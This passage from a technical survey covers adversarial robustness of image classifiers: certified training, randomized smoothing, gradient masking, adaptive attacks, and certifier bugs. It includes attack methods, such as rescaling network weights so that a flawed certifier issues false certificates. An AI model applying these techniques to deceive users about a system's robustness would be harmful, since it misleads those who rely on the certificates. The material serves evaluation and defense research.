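At 2/255, the mixed methods beat plain IBP by eight or nine points of certified accuracy and more than ten of clean accuracy. At 8/255, the limit on the RobustBench leaderboard, all the ReLU networks are within 0.6 points of one another in certified accuracy, and the differences between the newest methods are too small to mean much. When Melis and colleagues reran AD-CERT with the same settings, it certified 35.6% instead of 35.8%, a drop equal to most of its lead over CC-DIST. SortNet, a Lipschitz network, is almost five points ahead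 and has the best deterministic certificates in the table at this limit.

At 8/255, the verifier accounts for little of the low certified accuracy. It proved 35.8% accuracy for the AD-CERT network, and AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 36.7%, so the true robust accuracy lies between those figures. The network's adversarially trained teacher scored 42.0% under the same attacks and 73.6% on unchanged images, where AD-CERT scored 53.7%. But the verifier could not prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

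Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that tables like this one are a poor way to compare methods. Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and each row shows only one setting, so a method can look better merely because its authors chose a different trade-off. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched automatically for the whole range of best trade-offs, using 300 training runs for each method and task.

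Older methods did much better with this amount of tuning. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP, which uses linear relaxations for the last step of the bounds, gained almost six points of clean accuracy over its best published result, and SABR gained more than a point in both clean and certified accuracy. SABR was the better choice at that limit for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for the strongest guarantees, a difference that was not visible from single results. At 8/255, plain IBP from 2018 was still among the best methods for part of the range. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has been marginal since IBP training began.

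They also criticise the habit of choosing settings by their results on the test images. They did this themselves in their main comparison, to keep the numbers comparable with earlier ones, and then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a separate set of validation images. Every method did worse. All published figures of this kind, including those in the table, are therefore probably somewhat too high.

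Verification now takes a lot of computing time. Checking the SABR networks for 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 227 hours and left the ranking of the networks unchanged. Time limits do affect the certified accuracies themselves, however. Kaulen also contributed networks trained with MTL-IBP to the 2026 verification competition. At 2/255, one of them has 83.5% clean and 66.0% certified accuracy, both higher than AD-CERT's. A wider version has 85.4% clean accuracy but only 60.3% certified, and α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of its test images. The wider network's true robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 74.6%, so it is not yet known which of the two networks is more robust.

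### Classifying by a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the version that researchers now use. It turns any base classifier into a smoothed one:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of the image.
2. Classify the noisy image with the base classifier.
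3. Repeat this many times and return the class with the most votes.

A small change to the image barely alters the collection of noisy copies, so it can't alter the vote much. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and let q be the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. Since q is at most 1 − p, a simpler and slightly more cautious formula is

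R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and 90% of the votes for "cat", the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With 99% it is 1.16, and with 60% only 0.13.

To derive the formula, suppose "cat" has a share p of the votes at x, and an attacker moves the image by δ. We need the smallest share "cat" could have at x + δ for any base classifier. The worst base classifier outputs "cat" at the points that are common around x but rare around x + δ. For two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, how common a point is in one compared with the other depends only on its position along the direction of δ. So the worst classifier outputs "cat" on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and something else on the other.

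To give "cat" a share p at x, that boundary must lie at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. The move brings the image closer to it by ‖δ‖₂, which leaves "cat" with a share of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

This is still above one half whenever ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), the radius above. In the example with 90% of the votes, a change of length 0.3 leaves "cat" with at least Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or 75%. A linear base classifier attains the worst case, so the formula can't be improved without knowing more about the base classifier.

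### The hidden Lipschitz bound

Smoothing is closer to Lipschitz networks than it looks. Write g(x) for the share of votes that a class gets at x, and define a transformed score s(x) = Φ⁻¹(g(x)). Applying Φ⁻¹ to the worst-case share gives

s(x + δ) ≥ s(x) − ‖δ‖₂/σ

The same argument works with x and x + δ exchanged, so

|s(x + δ) − s(x)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂/σ

The transformed score therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. It is zero exactly where the class has half the votes, so it works like the single score F(x) of a two-class Lipschitz network. Substituting s(x) for F(x) and 1/σ for L in that network's certificate, |F(x)|/L, gives σ · Φ⁻¹(p) again.

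This bound holds even if the base classifier has an enormous Lipschitz constant or, like a transformer with standard attention, none at all. The limit comes from the added noise, so the network needs no special layers. More noise gives a smaller constant but makes the images harder to recognise. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194. The base classifier has to classify images correctly despite random changes hundreds of times as long as the adversarial ones that the certificate covers. An ordinary network can't do this, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

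### Sampling cost and failure probability

Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They first classify a small batch of noisy copies to guess the winning class. They then classify a large new batch, count the votes for that class and calculate a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9% probability. The radius formula uses this limit in place of p. If the limit isn't above one half, the classifier abstains.

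Here is what the number of copies does for σ = 0.5 when "cat" gets 90% of the votes:

| Noisy copies | Lower limit for p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.61 |
| Unlimited | 0.900 | 0.64 |

Large radii need many more copies. If all 10,000 votes agree, the lower limit is 0.9993 and the radius is 3.2σ, the largest possible with that many votes. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the number Cohen and colleagues used, the radius is 3.8σ, so ten times as many copies extend the maximum by about a fifth.

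The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the sampling produces a radius that is too large. A test on 1,000 images should therefore yield at most one invalid certificate on average. Lowering the risk or enlarging the radius takes more samples. Brau and colleagues regard the amount of sampling and the merely probabilistic guarantee as serious obstacles to practical use.

### Smoothing on ImageNet

Smoothing was the first method to give useful certificates on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and certified 49% of a sample of 500 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. Each figure is the best result over several noise levels and has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way.

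Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised these figures without training anything. They removed the noise before classifying. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind most image generators, learns to recover pictures from versions with known amounts of Gaussian noise, which is exactly the noise that smoothing adds. In such a model's training, a noisy picture has the form

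√a · (picture) + √(1 − a) · (standard noise)

where a runs from 1 for a clean picture down to almost 0. Carlini and colleagues chose the a for which (1 − a)/a equals σ², multiplied their noisy image by √a and let the model estimate the clean picture in a single step. With σ = 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, a is 0.8. An existing image classifier, a large transformer, then labelled the result. Running the full chain of many small denoising steps gave worse results as well as taking longer, since the model then tends to invent details that may belong to another class.

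| Method | Clean (for radius 0.5) | Certified at 0.5 | Clean (for radius 1) | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noise (2019) | 67% | 49% | 57% | 37% |
| Diffusion denoiser and transformer (2022) | 82.8% | 71.1% | 77.1% | 54.3% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights (2026) | not reported | not reported | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 1, smoothing certified more than twice as many images in 2022 as the largest Lipschitz network did four years later. The comparison is not quite fair to LipNeXt, which was trained on ImageNet alone, while the transformer used for smoothing was also trained on a larger collection of images. But smoothing's main advantage is that it can use such a classifier. Its certificates can improve whenever someone publishes a better classifier or denoiser, without new theory or training.

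Some later work has tried to reduce the computation required. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to produce similar internal features for an image at neighbouring noise levels, so that it can classify a noisy image without a separate denoiser. They report certified accuracy on ImageNet 5.3 points higher on average than earlier diffusion-based methods, and up to 11.6 points higher at large radii, with about 1/85 of the computation. Each certificate still requires classifying thousands of noisy copies of the image.

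## How claims of robustness have been overturned

Researchers using empirical methods and those using formal methods have both published robustness figures that later proved far too high. The empirical figures were usually wrong because the attacks used to test the networks failed for reasons unrelated to robustness. The theorems behind the formal methods have held, but programs meant to apply them have issued false certificates of robustness.

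### How a defense can blind an attack

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so a defense can stop them by making the gradient useless. This is called gradient masking, and it does not remove the adversarial examples.

Multiplying a classifier's scores by a large constant can make PGD fail without making the classifier more robust. The linear classifier in the worked example of PGD gave a picture of a cat a score of 0.3, where any positive score means "cat", and an attacker who could change each input by 0.1 could lower the score to −0.05. If every score is multiplied by 1,000, no labels change, and the altered picture, which now scores −50, is still labeled "dog". But the loss on the original picture is now about 10⁻¹³⁰, far below the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format, which is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD never moves if it starts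 at that picture. A researcher who ran only this attack would count the picture as robust.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found gradient masking in a published CIFAR-10 network. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, so PGD accomplished little. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant before the attack was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. Masking can also be accidental. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined a defense whose last step computed log(exp(y)). This is mathematically equal to y, but computing it made the gradients unstable. The defense failed once they removed the step.

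An attacker who knows about such a step can work around it. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense, with full knowledge of how that defense works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defenses, treats an evaluation without adaptive attacks as fundamentally flawed, because existing attacks and their settings come from work on older defenses.

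### Nine defenses, then thirteen

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine uncertified defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their inventors had all claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits on changes that the original papers had set. They found three causes of masking and a way around each:

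- Some defenses include a step with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into the ten digits 1111110000, and a tiny change to the pixel usually alters none of them. The attack keeps this step when it classifies the image, but substitutes a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient.
- Other defenses add randomness, so a gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next. The attack averages the gradients from many runs.
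- A third group passes the image through a long chain of computations, and the gradient vanishes or explodes on its way back. The attack replaces the chain with a simple approximation, or searches over a different set of variables for which the chain does nothing.

Two years later, nearly every new defense came with an adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen from recent conferences to cover a range of ideas, and circumvented them all with existing techniques. The inventors had often tested their defense with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own. Tramèr and colleagues sent the results to each team, and all agreed that the attacks worked except one, which didn't reply.

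The table gives some of the largest drops. The first three are from Athalye and colleagues and the last is from Tramèr and colleagues, all at an ℓ∞ limit of about 8/255.

| Defense | Dataset | Published accuracy under attack | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
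| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% |

The inventors of random resizing considered an attack that covered more of the random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible", and Athalye and colleagues later ran that attack.

k-Winners-Take-All masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a minute change to the image can switch a different set of units on and make the loss jump. The gradient describes only the tiny plateau on which it is computed. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slope over 20,000 random points around the image, which smooths out the jumps, and needed 100 steps of this to defeat nearly every image.

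Adding adversarial training did not make these defenses robust. Combining it with thermometer encoding or k-Winners-Take-All even gave worse results than using adversarial training alone. The network can't learn from adversarial examples that the attack fails to find during training.

Detectors have failed too, including one that compared an image's scores with those of noisy copies and rejected the image if they differed too much. Its inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. It caught PGD easily because PGD produces unusually confident mistakes, and it caught attacks that look for the smallest change because they stop so close to the decision boundary that noise pushes the image back across it. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores, averaged over noisy copies, matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The detector caught none of these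 images, even though it mistakenly rejects some unaltered ones.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with it.
- An attack still fails on some images when there is no limit on the changes.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
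- A larger limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign of masked gradients in its inventors' own results. Attacks computed on a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack, which was supposed to be stronger, left it at 80%. Researchers then began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defense was sound, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defenses mask gradients without showing the usual signs. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

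### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that didn't depend on the skill or the patience of whoever ran it. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if it survives them all:

- APGD with cross-entropy is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and resumes from the best point so far.
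- APGD with a different loss repeats the search towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class.
- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the scores, so masked gradients don't affect it.

The loss in the second attack removes the scaling problem. Its basic form divides the margin by the gap between the highest and the third-highest score:

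DLR = −(score of the true class − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the true class is "cat" and the top three scores are 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and 2.1 for "frog", the loss is −(4.1 − 3.6)/(4.1 − 2.1) = −0.25. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.25, so the slope doesn't vanish. The loss becomes positive only when the network gets the image wrong.

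Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. It found lower robust accuracy than published for all but two of the networks, and a version that used slightly more computation did so for all but one. For 13 networks, the drop was more than ten percentage points. They offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack.

A fixed test still misses weaknesses peculiar to one defense. Tramèr and colleagues said that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) offers a partial counterexample, a tool that assembles an attack for each defense from reusable parts that people had already invented. Tested on 24 defenses, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than the fixed test AutoAttack on ten, and did about as well or better on the rest.

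### Cleaning images with diffusion models

The most prominent failure since AutoAttack has been diffusion-based purification. Its best-known version, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the adversarial change as well. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. DiffPure's inventors reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a figure that *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) repeats. That would have put DiffPure, which uses no adversarial training, close to the best adversarially trained networks of 2024.

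Diffusion-based purification combines all the usual obstacles to an attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure to gradients that vanish or explode over the many denoising steps, the memory needed to store those steps, and the high randomness of the result. Early evaluations saved memory by approximating the gradient. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed it exactly, averaged it over the randomness, and found DiffPure and a similar defense less robust than their inventors had claimed. Talluri describes a 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues in which purification collapsed under correct gradients and proper sampling, even when the classifier took a majority vote over several cleaned copies.

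Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes, which are hard for a denoiser to separate from the picture itself. In *TARO*'s (2026) tests on CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy with two standard purifiers to 0.0%. The changes don't stay within an ordinary ε-ball, so this result doesn't contradict claims of robustness at ε = 8/255. A newer purifier kept accuracy at 85.4% under the same attack, and TARO did better still. But the attack was designed against older purifiers, and the history of this field gives little reason to rely on the newer purifiers' results until someone has designed an attack for them.

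These results don't undermine randomized smoothing with a diffusion denoiser, although it uses much the same components. Its certificate comes from counting the classifier's votes over noisy copies of the input, and doesn't depend on whether anyone can compute gradients.

### What has survived

Supporters of empirical methods can reply that the claims for their main method, adversarial training, have held up. Of the nine defenses from 2018, the two without masked gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims for either. They measured 47% accuracy under attack for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, who had measured 45.8% with their own twenty-step attack. After retesting dozens of networks, Croce and Hein still called adversarial training one of the few approaches that nobody had defeated.

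There is also some direct evidence that AutoAttack's estimates are close to the true robustness. On AD-CERT's network for a limit of 8/255, its figure was 0.9 points above the verifier's, so it overestimated the robustness by at most that much. However, that network was trained to be easy to verify, which may also make it easy to attack. Simple attacks can also miss adversarial examples. In the 2026 verification competition, the simple PGD attack found about 15% fewer than the best verifier.

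Some variants of adversarial training have proved less robust than reported. The amount of gradient masking in TRADES depends on the batch size, the learning rate and the weight on its robustness term, so two groups can both use TRADES and get figures of different reliability. Talluri also describes a subtler problem, imbalanced gradients, in which one part of the attack's loss dominates another and sends the search in a poor direction. An attack that handles the two parts separately beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. The newest leaderboard figures are therefore probably somewhat too high, but there is no sign that they will fall to zero.

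### Planting canaries in the training data

A robust accuracy of 50% is an average, and it reveals nothing about how fragile the weakest cases are. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, propose to look for weak cases by planting some. They borrowed the idea from audits of privacy, where researchers add unusual records to the training data and check whether the finished model reveals them. The audit has four steps:

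1. Train a reference network and compute m − ε‖∇m‖₁ for each training image, where m is the margin and the second term is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. This estimates the lowest margin in the ε-ball, and it would be exact for a linear classifier.
2. Take the lowest-ranked images, usually 1% of the training set, and give each the label of its runner-up class. These are the canaries. Their pixels stay the same.
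3. Train the defense as usual.
4. Select the canaries that the network has learned to mislabel, and use PGD to try to bring back the true label.

The experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with input changes limited to 8/255. MART is a form of adversarial training that puts more weight on misclassified images.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Attack success on ordinary images | Recovery of learned canaries |
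|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 64.3% |

The three methods score similarly on the usual measures but differ by up to 27 points on the canaries. With standard adversarial training, PGD recovered 61% of the learned canaries using small changes, within 4/255. Jung and Szyller can also weaken the canaries by moving each towards the decision boundary and retraining. Two rounds of this raised recovery for TRADES to 73.8%.

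It is less clear what the recovery rate measures. An ordinary attack changes the network's output from the right label to a wrong one, but here the network has memorised a wrong label and the attack restores the right one. If the network has learned well from the thousands of similar images with correct labels, the false label might be easy to reverse, and that would hardly be a fault. TRADES, with the lowest recovery rate, had also memorised the most false labels, 98% against 67% for standard adversarial training. So a recovery rate of 91.1% doesn't refute a robust accuracy of 51.3%, and Jung and Szyller don't claim that it does. They present the audit as a supplement that shows where a defense is weakest.

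They ran the same audit on two certified defenses. Under randomized smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. For a network trained with CROWN-IBP, the averages were 0.046 and 0.009, and about 4.6% of the canaries had a radius of zero. Both defenses correctly gave small radii where the networks were weak, and no attack succeeded within a certified radius.

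### When the certifier is wrong

A certificate is a theorem about real numbers, but the program that issues it has limited precision and may have bugs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents three ways to make the published certifier for GloRo Nets, the networks with an "abstain" class, approve predictions that weren't robust.

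The most damaging error was in the calculation of the Lipschitz constant. The program finds each layer's spectral norm by power iteration and rescales the vector to length 1 after every round, dividing by its length plus 10⁻⁹ to avoid division by zero. The added 10⁻⁹ is harmless for vectors of normal size. But if a layer's weights are so small that the vector's length is far below 10⁻⁹, the rescaled vector is much shorter than 1, and it shrinks again in the next round. The program then computes a norm that is much too low.

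To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and no protection against attacks. They halved all the weights in the second-to-last layer, doubled those in the last, and repeated this many times. The two changes cancel out, so the network gives the same answers and is just as easy to attack. But the certifier now computed a tiny Lipschitz constant and reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the program had certified, so the network's true robust accuracy was at most about 13%. Someone could publish such a network online, and anyone who checked it with this certifier would believe it was extremely robust.

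The second flaw was in the comparison of scores. To compute the "abstain" score, the program should have looked at every class except the winner, but it also left out any class whose score equalled the winner's. If all the scores were equal, no competitor remained, and the program certified the prediction at any radius, although the input lay exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker could find such an input by using gradient descent to search for an image that makes every score zero. Tobler and colleagues did this for networks trained on MNIST, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10.

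Rounding alone caused the third failure. In a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest number that the 32-bit floating-point format can store at full precision, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of zero. It divides the margin by this constant to get the certified radius, so the radius was unlimited and the program certified every input.

### Bounding the constant from above

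Even a correct implementation of the power method can give a false certificate. The method estimates a layer's spectral norm, which is the most the layer can stretch any vector, by measuring how much the layer stretches one particular vector. If the method stops early, the estimate is too low. The certified radius is then too large, because its formula divides by the Lipschitz bound L, which is computed from these estimates.

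Gram iteration, which Delattre and others published in 2023, approaches the norm from the other side. It works on the whole matrix instead of a single vector:

Mᵢ₊₁ = MᵢᵀMᵢ,  bound after n rounds = (‖Mₙ‖_F)^(1/2ⁿ)

Here ‖M‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the spectral norm. Each round squares the spectral norm, so taking the square root n times recovers the original value. Squaring also makes the largest singular value larger relative to the others, so the two norms soon become nearly equal.

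Take the matrix (2, 0; 0, 1), whose spectral norm is 2, and start the power method from (0.6, 0.8):

| Rounds | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.442 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.923 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.995 | 2.001 |
| 3 | 1.9997 | 2.000002 |

Stopping the power method after one round gives certified radii that are 4% too large. With an unlucky start at (0, 1), the method returns 1 however long it runs, and the radii are twice as large as they should be. Stopping Gram iteration early only makes the radii smaller than necessary.

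### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier checks code against a written specification. Their specification uses the definition of robustness and requires that if the program outputs "certified", no input within the given distance gets a different class. An error like the one with tied scores would make the proof fail.

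The program stores numbers as exact fractions. Because their numerators and denominators would grow enormously during Gram iteration, it truncates the fractions to 16 decimal places each round and adds an upper bound on the discarded part. It also rounds square roots up, using an ancient method that repeatedly replaces a guess r for √x with (r + x/r)/2. Starting from 2, the guesses for √2 are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142157, and they never fall below the true value.

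The repair made almost no difference for honestly trained networks. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the new program certified 95.74% of the test predictions at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the old one. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes, and each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds. The same computation took 19 hours for a small CIFAR-10 network, which had 57.7% clean accuracy and 35.95% certified accuracy at a radius of about 36/255. That certified accuracy was 0.22 points lower than the old program had reported.

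The proof covers only networks of dense layers with ReLU and no biases, which excludes all the competitive networks for CIFAR-10. Tobler and colleagues also took a few standard mathematical facts as axioms. More importantly, the specification describes a network that computes with real numbers, while the network in use rounds its results.

### Low precision, verifiers and smoothing

Rounding errors matter more for LipNeXt, which trains in the low-precision bfloat16 format. Brau and colleagues do not quantify the problem, but a rough calculation shows how it could affect the certificates.

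Rounding can leave LipNeXt's matrices slightly non-orthogonal. The network has 32 blocks with three orthogonal multiplications each. If each of these 96 matrices had a largest singular value of 1.002, the product bound would be 1.002⁹⁶, or about 1.21, and radii computed with L = 1 could be 21% too large. The user can easily correct this after training by bounding the norms of the stored weights with Gram iteration and using the result in the certificate.

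Rounding also affects the scores. Suppose that each computed score can differ from its exact value by up to η. The margin can then be wrong by 2η at the original image and by another 2η at the altered one, so the safe radius is

(M − 4η) / (√2 · L)

With M = 0.34, L = 1 and η = 0.01, it is 0.21 instead of 0.24. An error of 0.01 is quite possible in bfloat16, where neighbouring numbers between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart, so storing a score once can change it by almost 0.008. Running the finished network in a more precise format makes η much smaller, but proving a value of η for a deep network takes additional work.

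Other formal methods have had similar problems. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a set of test problems that exposed bugs in three established verifiers. Jung and Szyller point to a 2021 result by Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showing that an attacker can exploit rounding errors to break networks that a verifier has approved. Randomized smoothing assumes exact Gaussian noise, which no computer produces. In 2022 Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein constructed a case in which the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 despite an adversarial example at a distance of 0.8. Their corrected procedure was about as fast and gave matching certificates on the ordinary classifiers they tested.

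### Better searches and repairable defects

A better search for adversarial inputs is usually what exposes an inflated empirical robustness figure, and nobody can tell whether an even better search would lower the figure again. A false certificate comes from a specific defect, such as the added 10⁻⁹ or the treatment of ties. Repairing that defect stops it from producing more false certificates, and the theorem remains valid.

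The distinction isn't perfectly clean, because empirical evaluations also have bugs, such as those in the early attacks on Bayesian networks. Jung and Szyller cite a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini, who broke a defense called Sabre by fixing one line of code. But fixing an attack's code only gives a lower estimate of robust accuracy, and that estimate is still an upper bound on the true value.

Certificates are also easier to refute than claims of robust accuracy. As Jung and Szyller point out, a robust accuracy of 50% already allows for failures, so no single adversarial example contradicts it. But one adversarial example inside a certified radius proves that the certifier is wrong. Attacks are therefore an easy way to test formal methods, and the doctored MNIST network would have failed such a test immediately.

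Some researchers have tried to design attacks that are guaranteed to succeed. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) attack a network whose inner workings they can't see by training a small substitute to imitate it near one image. If an adversarial example for the substitute doesn't fool the real network, they add that example to the substitute's training data, shrink the search region and try again. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the substitute, this finds an adversarial example for the real network within a fixed number of rounds. The assumptions can't all hold if the network is robust at that image, because no such example exists. If the search fails, either the network is robust there or the substitute didn't meet the assumptions, and a verifier or a certificate is still needed to determine which.

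## What a proof costs in accuracy, and whether scale closes the gap

Networks with the best certificates still classify fewer images correctly than networks with the best results under attack. A comparison is fair only if both networks are tested under the same threat model. "None" in the table means nobody has published a certified figure for the network. The LipNeXt row uses a slightly smaller radius than the row above it.

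| CIFAR-10 network | Threat model | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, adversarially trained | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | none |
| AD-CERT's teacher, adversarially trained | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| AD-CERT, trained for a verifier | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet, 1-Lipschitz | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.8% | not reported | 40.4% |
| MeanSparse, adversarially trained | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | none |
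| LipNeXt, 512 million weights | ℓ2, 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | not reported | 55.8% |

At 8/255, MeanSparse leads SortNet by 39 points in clean accuracy and 35 points in robustness. Much of that lead comes from size and data, since MeanSparse builds on a very large network trained on 300 million generated images. AD-CERT and its teacher, which have the same seven layers, differ by 20 points in clean accuracy and 5 points in accuracy under attack.

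In the ℓ2 norm, the clean accuracies differ by only three points, but the robust figures differ by more than 31, even though LipNeXt is evaluated at a smaller radius, which is an easier test. Part of that gap may come from the certificates, because 55.8% is a lower bound on LipNeXt's true robust accuracy, while 87.3% is an upper bound on MeanSparse's.

| ImageNet network | Threat model | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
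|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, adversarially trained | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | none |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | ℓ2, 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | not reported | 41.2% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | ℓ2, 0.5 | 82.8% | not reported | 71.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | not reported | 22.4% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | ℓ2, 1 | 77.1% | not reported | 54.3% |

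Only the two rows at an ℓ2 radius of 1 share a threat model. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, a certificate of ℓ2 radius 1 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.66/255, while an ℓ∞ change of up to 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 6.1. The ImageNet figures therefore don't measure how much accuracy a model would lose if it had to be provably robust to ℓ∞ attacks.

### Two different gaps

The "gap" between certified and empirical robustness can mean that a network trained for certification is actually less robust than an adversarially trained one, or that a single network is more robust than a verifier can prove.

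Melis and colleagues measured both in five settings, using an adversarially trained teacher and an AD-CERT student with the same layers. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Task and ℓ∞ limit | Clean, teacher | Clean, student | Under attack, teacher | Under attack, student | Certified, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
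| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 93.8% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 72.4% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 33.2% | 31.1% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 42.0% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

On handwritten digits, requiring a proof lowers accuracy by almost nothing. At a limit of 0.3, the student's certified accuracy is slightly above its teacher's accuracy under attack. The loss is much larger on photographs, and on CIFAR-10 it grows with the limit. Most of the loss is in clean accuracy.

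The other gap, between a student's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy, is at most 3.3 points in every row. The teachers' gap is nearly as large as possible, since the verifier could not prove robustness on any of the first ten images for any teacher.

This second gap tends to widen as networks grow. Han and Kim trained several networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 2/255 and gave a verifier five minutes per image. A small network kept 63.0% accuracy under PGD, and the verifier proved an accuracy of 36.7%. A network with 17 million weights kept 74.1%, and the verifier proved 0.2%. The larger network is probably more robust, but the verifier could prove hardly any of its robustness in the time allowed.

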